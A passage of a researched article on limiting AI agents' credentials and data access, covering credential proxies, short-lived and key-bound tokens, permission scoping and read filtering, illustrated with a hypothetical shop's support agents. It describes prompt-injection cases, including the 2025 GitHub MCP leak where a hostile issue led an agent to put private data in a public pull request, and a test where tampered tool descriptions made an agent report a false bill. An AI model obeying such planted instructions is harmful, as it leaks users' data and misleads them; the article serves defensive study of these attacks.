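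Automated procedures fixed all four problems the same day by deleting the lines from the scripts and restricting the files to their owners. That was a reasonable first step, but an agent that runs as the owner of its configuration file can still read it, and so can an attacker who takes over the agent through prompt injection. Maiti doesn't mention replacing the exposed keys, which would otherwise still work for anyone who had copied them. Less severe problems on two machines, where tokens sat in scattered project files, were still unfixed when the paper appeared.

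Maiti's more thorough answer is a sidecar, a second container that runs beside each agent's container and holds the agent's keys. To call the model, the agent sends its request to `localhost:8443`, an address on its own machine. The sidecar adds the key, passes the request to Anthropic and returns the response. It can also limit the rate, size and destinations of requests. A separate network policy lets each type of agent reach only the hosts it needs, such as GitHub for research agents and Slack for operations agents.

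The fleet is moving to Kubernetes, a system for running containers, which groups an agent and its sidecar proxy into a unit called a pod. Standard Kubernetes network policies apply to whole pods, so they let the agent call any host the sidecar may call. To route all the agent's outbound traffic through the proxy, the operator has to add a rule inside the pod or run the proxy in a separate pod.

According to Maiti, the sidecar "eliminates the entire class of credential exposure vulnerabilities" that the audit found. The logic is sound for keys that exist only in the sidecar, but Maiti doesn't measure the effect. In the abstract, Maiti describes a 90-day deployment of the whole architecture, but later calls the sidecar part of the "current migration target" and acknowledges that the machines in use still have the old gaps. The dates don't fit a 90-day deployment either, since the first machine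 image is from February 3 and the third is from March 9, about five weeks later. The audit is good evidence of the problem in one company, but the case for the sidecar rests on its design. Maiti doesn't report how much delay the sidecar adds, whether agents complete as many tasks behind it, or how well it withstands attacks.

That company's experience also suggests that an operator who installs a proxy and gives it a new key still has to find the copies of the old key, then revoke that key at the provider in case the search missed any. OpenClaw now has its own credential proxy, but it is off by default.

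### Docker's sandboxes and Infisical's proxy

Docker and Infisical, which sells software for managing secrets, both document working systems in detail. They solve the problem for different situations.

Docker's version protects a developer who runs a coding agent on a laptop. The agent gets a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel, and the proxy runs outside it, on the laptop. The developer stores a key once, normally in the laptop's built-in keychain. Inside the virtual machine, the agent sees only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`. When the agent calls a service over HTTPS, the proxy matches the domain, looks up the key and overwrites the authentication header with it. The proxy doesn't add keys to unencrypted requests.

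Before an add-on package from outside Docker's own set can use a key, the developer must approve both the key and the domains that may receive it. If nobody is there to approve them, as in an automated build, the agent starts without the key. By default, though, a stored service key is available to every sandbox on the laptop. A developer who runs one agent on private work and another on unfamiliar code should restrict each key to a named sandbox.

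Docker's documentation describes two exceptions. An agent that works on a project folder can read every file in it, including any keys in a `.env` file, even in the mode that prevents it from changing the originals. Maiti's audit found the same habit of keeping keys in project files, and no proxy can correct it. The other exception is SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines. Docker forwards the developer's SSH agent (a helper program that holds private keys, unrelated to AI) into the sandbox by default. Programs in the sandbox can't copy the private keys, but they can use the helper to sign or authenticate with them.

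Infisical's proxy serves a team whose agents run on several machines. It should run on a separate host, so that someone who takes full control of an agent's machine still can't access the process that holds the keys. The proxy has its own identity, which can read secrets. An agent's identity has a "Proxy" permission, which lets the agent use a secret in outgoing requests without reading its value. If someone mistakenly gives the agent permission to read that secret too, the launcher will not start unless the operator overrides the check.

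The proxy rechecks these permissions every 60 seconds. When an operator revokes an agent's access, the proxy drops that agent's credentials at the next check. If a permission is missing on the proxy's side, the proxy forwards the request without a key and leaves the provider to reject it.

Infisical has since deprecated this product. Existing services keep working, but customers can no longer set up new ones, and Infisical directs them to its successor, Agent Vault. Agent Vault uses the same basic method, a forward proxy that intercepts TLS and attaches credentials to outgoing requests. These tools are young, so an operator should expect to migrate.

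### What a misled agent can still do

The main objection to credential injection, which Kenney and colleagues raised, is that a misled agent can misuse a key without seeing it. The proxy attaches the key to harmful and useful requests alike if they go to the right host. The dvergr documentation calls this remaining risk "use-not-read", and its examples are running up costs, sending data out through a permitted call and abusing write permission. Docker's SSH exception has the same weakness.

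The objection is correct, and injecting the key would do little by itself to protect the shop's customers. If a hostile ticket persuaded an agent to copy the customer list and the proxy checked only the host, the proxy would add the key to every request and the agent would have the whole list in 50 seconds. Revoking the agent's access wouldn't help much either. Even if someone noticed at once, a proxy that checks permissions every 60 seconds might not block the agent until after the last page had arrived.

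Still, the shop is better off than if the key had leaked. A thief's requests would never appear in the shop's own logs, whereas a misled agent can act only through the proxy, and only while its access lasts, and the proxy records every request under the agent's name. Most importantly, the shop can refuse requests. The allowlist for ticket 4711 blocks the agent's first attempt to list customers, and the agent has no key to try elsewhere.

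Even then, the agent could post a false or abusive reply to customer 812, because posting replies is part of its job. It could also leak data through permitted requests. Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any domain on the proxy's allowlist, so an operator has to consider what each permitted domain could receive as well as what it provides.

The damage a compromised agent behind a proxy can do to data depends on which requests the proxy accepts and what the key permits. Hartman's comparison rates the damage from such an agent as "minimal", which is fair for the key itself. The dvergr project's remedies include quotas for each secret, permitted methods for each destination and human approval for destructive calls. Its first line of defence is a key with few permissions. If the shop's real key can't read payment data, a mistake in the proxy's policy can't expose any.

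## How are temporary keys made narrow enough for one task?

The shop's real key has to work for tickets from any of its 50,000 customers, so it allows far more than ticket 4711 needs. A temporary token can be narrower because it only has to serve one ticket. A program that holds the real key requests a new credential from the provider that allows less and expires soon. Engineers call this minting a token, and they call the program a broker. The shop's proxy can also act as the broker.

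In Hartman's draft, the agent sends the broker a signed request that names the service, the action, the resource and the number of seconds the token should last. The broker checks the request against its policy, fetches the long-lived credential, mints the token and passes it to the agent. The request also includes the agent's reason for asking, to help people who investigate an incident later. Hartman forbids the broker to consider this reason when deciding, because a compromised agent could write whatever was most likely to succeed.

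### Making a smaller credential from a larger one

On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a program can temporarily take on a role, a named set of permissions, by calling `AssumeRole`, which returns credentials that expire. If the program attaches a session policy to the call, the credentials allow only what the role's policy and the session policy both allow, according to AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*.

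Suppose the shop keeps photos of delivered parcels in AWS storage, with one folder per customer. All 20 agents use a role that can read, write and delete any photo. For ticket 4711, the broker attaches a session policy meant to allow only reading from customer 812's folder, but someone has also added the payment archive to that policy by mistake.

| Action | Role's policy | Session policy | Result |
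|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer 812's photos | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Read customer 813's photos | Allows | Doesn't allow | Refused |
| Delete a photo | Allows | Doesn't allow | Refused |
| Read the payment archive | Doesn't allow | Allows | Refused |

A mistake in the session policy can't give the agent more access than the role has. But if the broker doesn't attach a session policy, the agent gets all of the role's permissions. Only the role sets the upper limit, because the permissions of the program that makes the call don't count. AWS's *AssumeRole* limits session policies to 2,048 characters, which is plenty for one ticket but not for a long list of customers.

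GitHub has a similar method for GitHub Apps, which are integrations that an organisation installs on its repositories. The app signs a short statement of its identity and exchanges it for an installation token, which expires after one hour. According to GitHub's guide to these tokens, the request can name up to 500 repositories and a set of permissions, neither of which can exceed what the app already has. For the user who only wanted a summary of one repository's open issues, the operator could request a token that can only read issues in that repository. Both limits are optional, and a request that omits them returns a token with all of the app's access, so the operator's own code should refuse to send such a request.

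OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program act on a user's data without learning the user's password. In 2020, RFC 8693 defined token exchange, OAuth's general method for minting tokens. The program sends the authorization server (the service that issues tokens) a subject token, which represents the user, and can add an actor token, which represents the agent. The server returns a new token that can have a narrower scope and record that the agent is acting for the user.

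The Internet-Draft *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, July 2026) describes two weaknesses in token exchange when one agent passes work to another. First, the standard treats the record of who delegated to whom as information only, so nothing forces permissions to shrink at each step. Second, a flaw disclosed in February 2026 lets a compromised program in the chain combine a subject token from one delegation with an actor token from another, and the server then signs a token for a delegation that never happened. Sweeney proposes a signed receipt for every handover. The shop's agents don't delegate, so neither weakness affects them, but an assistant that starts helper agents could be exposed to both.

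### Binding a token to a key pair

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which RFC 9449 standardised in 2023, makes a copy useless by itself. The token's holder has a pair of cryptographic keys and signs messages with the private key. The public key is enough to verify the signatures but not to produce them.

Before agent 7 asks for a token, its software generates a new key pair. It sends the public key with the request, and the issuer puts a fingerprint of that key in the token. For every API call, the agent's software signs a short proof containing the HTTP method and the address. The API checks that the proof's signature matches the fingerprint and that the method and address match the request. If the token ends up in a log or in a reply to a customer, whoever finds it can't sign new proofs. A stolen proof isn't much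 use either, because the API won't accept a proof for reading ticket 4711 with a request for the customer list.

DPoP fails if a thief takes both the private key and the token, as Hartman acknowledges. An operator who stores them in the same file therefore gains little from DPoP. It also doesn't protect against an agent that follows hostile instructions, because the agent's software signs harmful requests the same way it signs useful ones.

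The biggest practical obstacle is that both the issuer and the API have to support the proof check. *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* (Posta, 2026) reports that GitHub's personal access tokens, ordinary API keys and the great majority of OAuth tokens for hosted software come without one. An API that ignores the proof will accept a stolen token from anyone. Hartman's solution for these services is a proxy that checks the proof and then injects the real credential.

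### What an expiry time buys

If a theft is equally likely at any moment in a token's life, the thief can use the token for half of that life on average. That is 7.5 minutes for a 15-minute token, 30 minutes for a GitHub installation token and 45 days for a key that the operator replaces every 90 days.

However, 7.5 minutes is more than enough time for a program to copy the shop's whole customer list, which takes only 50 seconds. A 15-minute token stolen at a random moment has at least 50 seconds left about 94% of the time. Cutting its life to 60 seconds, as in Hartman's sample request, reduces that to about 17%, but the thief would still have 30 seconds on average, enough to copy 30,000 customer records. Narrowing the scope works much better, because a token that can only read customer 812's orders gives the thief the same few orders whether it lasts one minute or fifteen.

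How much expiry helps depends on when the token is stolen. It works best against someone who finds a token in an old log, since the token will almost certainly have expired. The worst case is a ticket containing an attacker's text, because the agent gets its token when it starts the ticket and reads that text seconds later, with nearly all of the token's life remaining.

Hartman suggests token lifetimes of seconds to minutes, while Sweeney recommends 15 minutes, with a maximum of one hour. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, a guide for operators of agents, recommends a separate session policy for each task and sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. A token that expires too early interrupts the agent mid-task. Since a support ticket takes about a minute, the shop could use tokens that last two or three minutes.

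Expiry doesn't stop an agent from misusing a token before it expires or from requesting another. Hartman's tokens can't be renewed, and an agent has to prove its identity again to get a new one. But an agent that has read a hostile ticket still passes the identity check, because it is the same program on the same machine. The shop can close this gap by having its ticket system, rather than the agent, request the tokens. The system would request one when it assigns ticket 4711, allow perhaps one replacement, and request none after the ticket closes.

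### How long a revocation takes

If the shop notices agent 7 misbehaving, it will want to cut off access before the token expires. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that nobody can revoke temporary credentials after AWS issues them. But AWS evaluates their permissions each time they are used, so an administrator can still cut off access by changing the role's permissions.

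AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that adds a rule to the role denying all access to sessions that began before a cutoff time. AWS sets the cutoff about 30 seconds in the future because the rule takes time to spread through its systems. If the shop's provider had a similar delay, an agent could copy another 30,000 customer records in those 30 seconds.

The rule also affects every session of the role that began before the cutoff. If all 20 agents share one role, the shop has to interrupt all of them to stop agent 7. Giving each agent its own role would avoid this. The rule doesn't affect sessions that begin after the cutoff, so an agent that can still get new credentials is working again half a minute later. The shop should therefore set the broker to refuse agent 7 before revoking the existing sessions.

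Hartman expects some delay to remain wherever a service caches its authorization decisions, and so relies mainly on very short token lifetimes. Sweeney's draft is stricter, requiring a revoked token to stop working within one second and all tokens derived from it within five. Sweeney gives no measurements of a system that meets these requirements, but they are plausible because every call in the design passes through one server, which only has to check whether the token is still valid.

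### Should the agent hold a token at all?

Hartman's draft compares three ways to give an agent access:

| Model | What the agent holds | How access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy every call | A token that only the proxy accepts | The proxy stops accepting it |
| Mint a short-lived token | A temporary credential for the API | The credential expires |
| Lend the long-lived key | The real key | The broker has the provider revoke it |

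Hartman advises against lending the key except for old APIs where nothing else is possible. The agent holds the real key for the whole task, and if revocation fails, the key keeps working indefinitely. Hartman also says a proxy works with any API, so the only apparent reason to lend a key is to avoid the work and delay of running a proxy.

The disagreement is about the other two models. Hartman prefers minting where the provider supports it, partly to avoid the delays and outages that a proxy can cause. Unlike a proxy, the broker doesn't need to understand the format of every API's requests and responses. Large cloud providers have also used minting at a very large scale for years.

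Posta, who builds the agentgateway proxy and works for a company that sells a version of it, calls this preference "backward" for most companies. A minted token is still a reusable secret, and hostile text can mislead the program that holds it. Binding the token to a key pair would help, but most services don't check the binding. Many services also can't mint the token the agent needs.

Hartman lists GitHub among the platforms that can mint tokens, while Posta gives it as an example of one that can't, because they mean different tokens. An installation token lets the agent act as an app. If the agent has to act as a particular user, that user must first give consent in a browser, and some program has to store the resulting token for later calls.

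Like Posta, Vercel, Cloudflare, LangChain and Anthropic add credentials outside the agent's environment, according to Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained*. Infisical also sells a product that does this, so its claim that the industry is converging on this approach deserves some caution.

Posta concedes that a proxy that stores every user's tokens becomes a valuable target. A broker that mints tokens also has to hold long-lived credentials, which weakens this argument for minting. Hartman rates a break-in at the broker as the most severe threat in the draft.

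Neither Hartman nor Posta provides measurements, and whether a minted token or a proxy is better depends on the job. An agent that moves large files into cloud storage should probably have a minted token, since the provider can enforce narrow limits and a proxy would have to carry all the data. The support agents make small requests, and the shop wants to check the customer number in each one, so it needs the proxy anyway. The two models can also be combined. Posta's gateway can exchange the agent's token for a provider token and attach that to the request, so the proxy holds a narrower credential and the agent holds no provider credential. In Sweeney's design, the agent has a key-bound token that works only at the proxy.

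The draft has little formal standing. Hartman published it as an individual on March 29, 2026, and no IETF working group had adopted it. It expired on September 30, and no second version appears to have followed. Token exchange and DPoP are separate, finished standards, so the expiry doesn't affect them. Work on the subject continues. According to Sweeney, the IETF's OAuth group added agents that act for users to its charter in June.

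### Who decides what a task needs?

An administrator can define the support agents' permissions once, in a template, because every ticket needs the same three requests. Software then fills in the ticket and customer numbers. AWS's guide for agents suggests starting from records of the access an agent has used, which an AWS tool can turn into a policy. It also warns against widening an agent's permissions after every access error without checking whether the agent should have had access. Permissions added this way accumulate because nobody removes them.

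A general assistant has no such template, so an administrator who sets its permissions in advance has to cover everything a user might ask for. South describes this as at odds with least privilege.

Users could instead set the limits themselves. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, built a demonstration website where users choose which of their data each agent may access and how far they trust it. Highly trusted agents must authenticate again after two hours, and low-trust agents after five minutes. Users can manage this for a few agents and websites, but South expects them to face thousands of permission requests as agents multiply, and to start approving them by reflex.

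There may also be no single best scope for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines Google's catalogue of 517 APIs, which lists the scopes that allow each operation. Any one of the listed scopes is enough, and Google leaves the choice to the developer. Suppose the shop's provider offered one scope for reading orders and payments and another for reading and editing orders. Either would let an agent look up a parcel, but each also grants access that the other doesn't. Someone has to judge whether letting the agent read payments unnecessarily is worse than letting it edit orders unnecessarily.

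The third possibility is to derive the permissions from the task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains why this is easier for agents than for people. Companies give employees permissions by role because nobody could reset them for every task, but an agent's task arrives as text, so software can calculate the permissions when it assigns the work. An agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is. But Parkinson and colleagues note that estimated permissions can be too narrow or too broad.

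*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes a system called PAuth, which derives permission from the user's plain-language request. The paper's main criticism of OAuth is that a scope specifies a type of action but not what the action applies to. Spending limits don't solve this. If a user asks an agent to pay $100 and the limit is $500, the agent could pay $499 without breaking any rule. PAuth aims to authorize only the operations that the request implies.

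### RATION's limits from requests and past runs

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea more thoroughly than the other work here. Its system combines limits the user states with limits it infers from earlier runs of similar tasks. Most of the team works at Perplexity, an AI search company.

Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and extracts explicit limits, such as a permitted email recipient, a maximum amount per transfer or a maximum number of emails. It also assigns the request to a category, such as scheduling. Each category has a list of permitted tools and thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that write data or contact a third party, and the amount of text the model processes. RATION normally sets each threshold at a level that 95% of past harmless runs stayed under.

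While the agent works, ordinary code checks every tool call before it runs. The code blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool that isn't on the list. If a call would exceed a threshold, the code holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then raises that threshold by half, so the thresholds slow a misled agent down but don't stop it. An agent that starts with a limit of 8 writes could reach 27 after three warnings.

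The team planted hostile instructions in the data that agents read in four sets of test tasks, and measured how often the attacks succeeded and how often the agents still completed their tasks:

| Test set | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | With RATION | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | With RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 65.7% | 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 55.1% | 57.3% |
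| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 58.2% | 76.9% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 59.0% |

Without attacks, RATION had little effect on how many tasks the agents completed. None of the 13 other defences did better on both measures in any test set. One of them, Tool Filter, allowed fewer attacks on DTap (11.2%), but its agents completed only 27.3% of their tasks under attack.

Most of the protection came from the limits in the user's request. On AgentDyn, they reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the list of tools lowered it to 5.9%, and adding the thresholds lowered it to 1.4%. However, the thresholds also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%.

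RATION also helped when there was no attacker. In one test, an agent requested a web address that didn't exist and received an error. Undefended agents often then went outside their instructions, for example by trying other addresses on the same site, and 83.3% of their runs were unsafe, compared with none of the runs with RATION.

The results will probably be weaker in practice. The past runs came from the same test sets as the new tasks, so the categories fitted unusually well. A request that fits no category gets access to every tool, with the loosest thresholds of any category. The tests on AgentDyn, AgentDojo and ASB used GPT-4.1, an old model by December 2026. On the telecom tasks in DTap, RATION also used about a third more text than an undefended agent.

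On those telecom tasks, attackers who knew how RATION worked and could revise each attack up to 200 times raised their success rate from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. All of their successful revised attacks changed the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION assumes nobody has tampered with. In one case, the attacker added a false billing rule to a tool's description. The agent looked up the right bill, for $75.89, but told the user it was $80. Restoring the original descriptions before each run lowered the success rate to 1.2%.

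RATION also treats the user's request as trusted, which suits a personal assistant because the person making the request owns the data. In the shop, the request comes from a customer. If a model derived the limits from the text of ticket 4711, customer 812 could write "please check customer 813's orders" and gain access to them. The shop should take the customer number from the account that submitted the ticket and ignore any permissions the text implies.

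### A lease for a single call

A token can be narrower than a task. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a "lease" that covers one call to a remote MCP tool. The lease specifies the tool, operation, object and permitted inputs, and is bound to the caller's key.

The lease also names the program that should carry out the call on the provider's side. Even if an agent has a valid token for the right server, the provider might since have rolled the server back to a version with a security flaw or routed requests through an undeclared proxy. A separate service therefore checks the state of the provider's program shortly before the call. A gate on the provider's side checks the lease and the result of that check immediately before the tool runs.

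In tests of six kinds of misuse, such as calling the wrong tool or reusing one step's permission for another, ordinary OAuth blocked none. Short-lived tokens with limits on the request blocked four, and the full system blocked all six. The full system also increased the 95th-percentile response time for normal calls from 12.2 to 15.3 milliseconds.

In a separate test, the full system blocked all 190 attacks. When the team removed the check that ties a lease to the caller's key, 20 attacks got through, all of which replayed a stolen token or used another client's lease. This supports binding tokens to keys, as DPoP does. The team also varied how old a check of the provider's program could be. When the gate accepted results up to 50 milliseconds old, it caught every case in which the program changed between the check and the call. With a limit of 500 milliseconds it caught 60%, and with a limit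 of five seconds it caught none. The exact figures depend on delays the team built into the test.

The results are encouraging but preliminary, because the team designed the attacks itself and ran the main tests in a local simulation. The work didn't address prompt injection, so a misled agent could still request a lease for a harmful call. The design also needs every provider to install a gate that nobody can bypass, which an operator such as the shop can't arrange alone.

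### When the provider's scopes are too broad

Suppose the shop's provider can issue tokens but offers only five scopes: `tickets:read`, `tickets:write`, `orders:read`, `customers:read` and `payments:read`. The narrowest useful token for ticket 4711 has the two ticket scopes and `orders:read`. The provider itself refuses any request made with this token for payment data or the customer list.

The token still allows the agent to read any customer's orders and reply to any ticket. If the token lasts 15 minutes and reading each customer's orders takes one request, an agent at full speed could collect the orders of 9,000 customers. The shop can't mint a narrower token because the provider has no scope that limits access to customer 812. Hartman lists this dependence on the provider's scopes as a weakness of minting.

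The shop can express the missing limits in a token of its own. The proxy keeps the provider's token and gives the agent one that only the proxy accepts, with contents roughly like these:

```
{
  "agent": "agent-07",
  "allowed": [
    "GET /tickets/4711",
    "GET /customers/812/orders",
    "POST /tickets/4711/replies"
  ],
  "max_calls": 10,
  "expires_in_seconds": 180
}
```

The proxy signs this token so the agent can't alter it, and attaches the provider's token only to requests on the list. Sweeney's tokens work similarly, specifying permitted operations, resources and a maximum number of calls.

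Only the proxy enforces these finer limits, so someone who obtained the provider's token could read every customer's orders until it expired. The shop should therefore create the narrowest token the provider offers and make it expire quickly, even though the agent never sees it.

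## How can a proxy keep an agent from reading restricted data?

The shop can restore a deleted customer record from a backup, but it can't take back a customer's address once a stranger has read it. Reads therefore need protection even though they change nothing. Whatever an agent fetches stays in its context, the text its model works from, and can reappear in anything the agent sends later in the session. The most reliable way to prevent this is to keep the data from reaching the agent.

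For ticket 4711, the shop's proxy can limit reading at five levels:

| Level | Limit for ticket 4711 | What the proxy must know |
|---|---|---|
| Host | `api.shopdata.example` only | Which services the job needs |
| Method and path | GET on tickets and orders | Which addresses the API has and what each returns |
| Record | Customer 812 only | Which ticket the agent is working on and who wrote it |
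| Field | Order status and delivery, no payment data | The format of the provider's responses |
| Amount | One customer, at most 50 orders | How the API divides long lists, and what the agent has already read |

### Hosts, paths and records

A rule that allows an entire host is easy to write, but that host may hold all of the shop's data. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, lets an operator list the services an agent may reach. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, if the operator doesn't name a service's protocol, the proxy forwards the traffic without inspecting it. Listing `api.shopdata.example` without a protocol would therefore let the agent reach every path on that host.

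Rules for methods and paths are narrower, but a "read-only" setting can still be too broad. In NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, the `read-only` preset permits GET, HEAD and OPTIONS on every path. An agent with that preset couldn't delete a customer, but it could read every customer's payments. To prevent that, the shop has to list the paths the agent is allowed to read.

The proxy and the API must interpret each address the same way. Suppose an agent requests `/customers/812%2F..%2F813/orders`, where `%2F` is an encoded slash and `..` means "go up one level". A proxy rule that allows any path beginning with `/customers/812` would permit this request, and an API that decodes the slashes might return customer 813's orders. OpenShell rejects encoded slashes by default.

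For agents that use MCP, the proxy filters by tool name instead of path. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may search Gmail messages and create drafts but not delete anything.

Both the provider and the proxy have to check requests for individual records, and providers often get their check wrong. An API may check that a caller can use an operation but not whether it can use it on a particular record. According to Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Broken Object Level Authorization?*, the security organisation OWASP ranks this as the top API risk. Auth0, which sells login software, gives the example of the address `profile/42`. The API has to check the caller's permission for that profile, not just whether the caller is user 42, because an administrator may also have good reason to open it.

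The shop's key works for any customer, even when the provider checks it correctly, so the proxy still has to match the customer number in each request to the ticket. It can read the number from `/customers/812/orders`, but `/orders/55120` doesn't show whose order it is. For addresses like the second, the proxy must either look up the owner before forwarding the request or refuse the request. The shop's proxy can refuse them because its agents don't need them.

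### Fields and amounts

A permitted record may still contain data the agent shouldn't have. The provider might return an order like this:

```
{
  "order": 55120,
  "status": "shipped",
  "left_warehouse": "Tuesday",
  "payment": {"card_ending": "4417", "billing_address": "..."},
  "staff_note": "Possible fraud, check before refund"
}
```

The agent needs only the first three fields to answer customer 812, so the proxy can copy those into a new response and drop the rest. A list of fields to keep is safer than a list of fields to remove, because the provider may add a new field, such as `phone`, that a removal list would let through. Neither list removes restricted data from free text, such as a card number that a customer typed into a ticket field the agent has to read.

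Operators should check what a product's "response filtering" actually removes. The proxy in *Credentials & Connections* removes only the credential it injected, so customer data passes through unchanged. That proxy also withholds any response it can't process, and a field filter should do the same. Otherwise, a change in the provider's response format could silently disable the filter.

Better still, the provider can leave out the unwanted fields, so that they don't enter the proxy's memory or logs either. The provider can also apply the same rule to every route to the data. The guidance for GraphQL, a query language for APIs, recommends keeping authorization rules in one place in the provider's core code. If each entry point has its own copy of a rule, the copies can become inconsistent and show users different data. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) argues that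 databases should also enforce rules about where data flows, just as they took over access control from applications.

The last level of control is the amount of data an agent can read. A rate limit counts requests, but a single request for 5,000 records per page may return more data than a hundred ordinary requests. The proxy can cap the page size and keep a running total of the records read for each ticket. A support agent should read only one customer's record per ticket.

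### Requests that simple rules misjudge

GraphQL causes trouble for rules based on methods and paths. A GraphQL server usually has a single address for all requests, according to GraphQL's *Serving over HTTP*, and the client describes the data it wants in the body:

```
POST /graphql

{"query": "{ customer(id: 812) { orders { status } payments { card } } }"}
```

The proxy can't use the method and path alone to distinguish this query from one that requests only order statuses or one that deletes a customer. It has to parse the query, and products differ in how deeply they parse it. OpenShell checks the request's name, its outermost fields, and whether it reads or writes. The outermost field here is `customer`, so a rule that permits `customer` also permits the payments inside it. OpenShell has no setting for the value in `id: 812`, so it can't enforce the record limit either.

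MuleSoft's *GraphQL Access Control Policy* passes the name of a query's first outermost field to its rules. A rule that allowed `customer` and checked only this name would also allow a query that asked for `customer` first and a list of all customers second. Microsoft's API Management gateway can apply a rule to each field, and can remove one field and forward the rest of the query, but the operator must first import the API's schema, the formal description of its types and fields.

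A client can also send the identifier of a query stored on the server instead of the query's text. MuleSoft's gateway passes such requests on without checking them, while OpenShell rejects them by default. Because GraphQL lets a client request the same field several times under different names, one request can fetch customers 812, 813 and 814. MuleSoft's *GraphQL Operation Limits Policy* caps these repetitions, the number of outermost fields and the depth of nesting.

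The shop could avoid most of this difficulty because its agents need only a few queries. It could write them in advance, insert the customer number from the ticket system, and refuse all other queries. OpenShell supports part of this with a register of approved queries. The proxy then only has to check whether a query is approved, which is much easier than determining what an unfamiliar query will return.

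Search and export functions bypass record rules in any kind of API. A rule for `/customers/812` doesn't apply to `GET /search?q=refund`, which may return orders from hundreds of customers, or to an exported file of last month's orders. In Metere's Gmail example, the permitted search tool may reach the whole mailbox. If an agent needs search, the proxy can filter the results by customer, but it also has to correct the total, because a response that shows one order and "312 results" reveals that 311 others matched. Exported files are often compressed or in formats the proxy can't filter, so the shop should leave exports off the allowlist.

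A read-only policy prevents changes but can still allow leaks, because a request that fetches data can also send data out. Suppose the shop lets its agents check parcels with a delivery company at `GET /track?number=...`. A misled agent could put a customer's home address in place of the tracking number, and the address would end up in the delivery company's logs, where an attacker who ran the service could read it. OpenShell can compare the value with a pattern, and a stricter proxy could accept only a tracking number from the order it has just forwarded.

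### The GitHub case of 2025

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated how permitted calls can combine to leak data. Its *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who had connected Claude Desktop to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server. The user had one public repository and several private ones. Anyone could file an issue in the public repository, and the researchers filed one containing hostile instructions.

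The user then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent, running on Claude 4 Opus, read the hostile issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it into a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository. The pull request included the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

The server had no bug. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the server gave the agent access to private information because it worked through the user's account. So one credential covered both the private data and the public page. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* identifies three conditions that make such attacks possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them would have stopped this leak.

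Invariant Labs, which sells software for enforcing such rules, proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. The proxy records the first repository the agent uses and blocks calls to any other. This rule is simple and would have worked here, but it also prevents legitimate work such as copying a fix between two projects.

GitHub (2025) responded to the wider risk in August by having its server scan the inputs of tool calls that involve public repositories and block any call that contains an exposed secret, such as an access token. Users can normally override the block. GitHub states that the scan won't stop leaks of other data, which would include salaries and travel plans.

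### What checks on single calls can catch

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, a benchmark that Ting Liu published in June 2026 and revised in November, measures how much protection checks on individual calls can provide. Liu wrote 18 attacks and 25 legitimate workflows for MCP-style tools. A script ran every step, so the results don't depend on whether an attack would fool a model.

Without checks on individual calls, all 18 attacks succeeded. A set of common safeguards, including ownership checks and approval prompts that someone always accepted, still let 11 through. Declining the prompts reduced that to 3 attacks, but then only 14 of the 25 workflows finished. Liu built two separate systems that checked the caller, the permission and the actual record on every call. Both stopped all 18 attacks and completed all 25 workflows.

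Liu then removed the checks one at a time. Without the check that looks up the actual record, the 18 attacks still failed, but a test designed to exploit the missing check gained unauthorised read access by describing the record falsely. The shop's proxy would have the same weakness if it accepted an agent's claim that order 55120 belonged to customer 812 without looking up the order.

The most important result for reads, which came from outside the 18 attacks, was that an agent could leak a sensitive note through both systems if it had permission to read the note and write to a destination. The agent could read the note and then pass the text on as an ordinary argument. Both systems allowed this because each call was permitted and nothing in the second call showed where the text had come from.

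Liu tested two remedies on real MCP servers, in 132 combinations of workflow and protection. The first, a session budget, restricts where the agent may send anything after it has read something sensitive. The second keeps the sensitive text outside the agent and gives it a handle, a reference that the agent can pass on but can't open. When the agent asks to send a handle's contents somewhere, the system checks whether that destination may receive them.

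| Workflow | Checks on each call | Session budget | Handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret copied to a permitted destination that shouldn't receive it | Leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Unrelated note sent after reading a secret | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Secret saved to a suitable private file | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Secret the agent already knew sent to a web address | Leaked | Blocked | Leaked |
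| Secret with a missing or wrong label | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |

Handles did best overall, but they suit only data the agent doesn't need to understand. The support agent has to read the order status to answer the customer, but not the delivery address. The shop could give the agent a handle in place of the address, and the proxy would insert the address when the reply goes out.

In a separate test with live models and 24 tasks, hostile text reached gpt-6.1-sol in 141 of 144 sessions, but the model never tried to act on it. DeepSeek-v4-pro achieved the attacker's goal in 4 sessions without checks. With checks, the systems blocked all ten of its attempts. When there was no attack, the checks reduced the number of tasks gpt-6.1-sol completed from 19 to 16 or 17, partly because Liu derived the permissions from one reference solution to each task. An agent that chose a different date or title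 could be refused.

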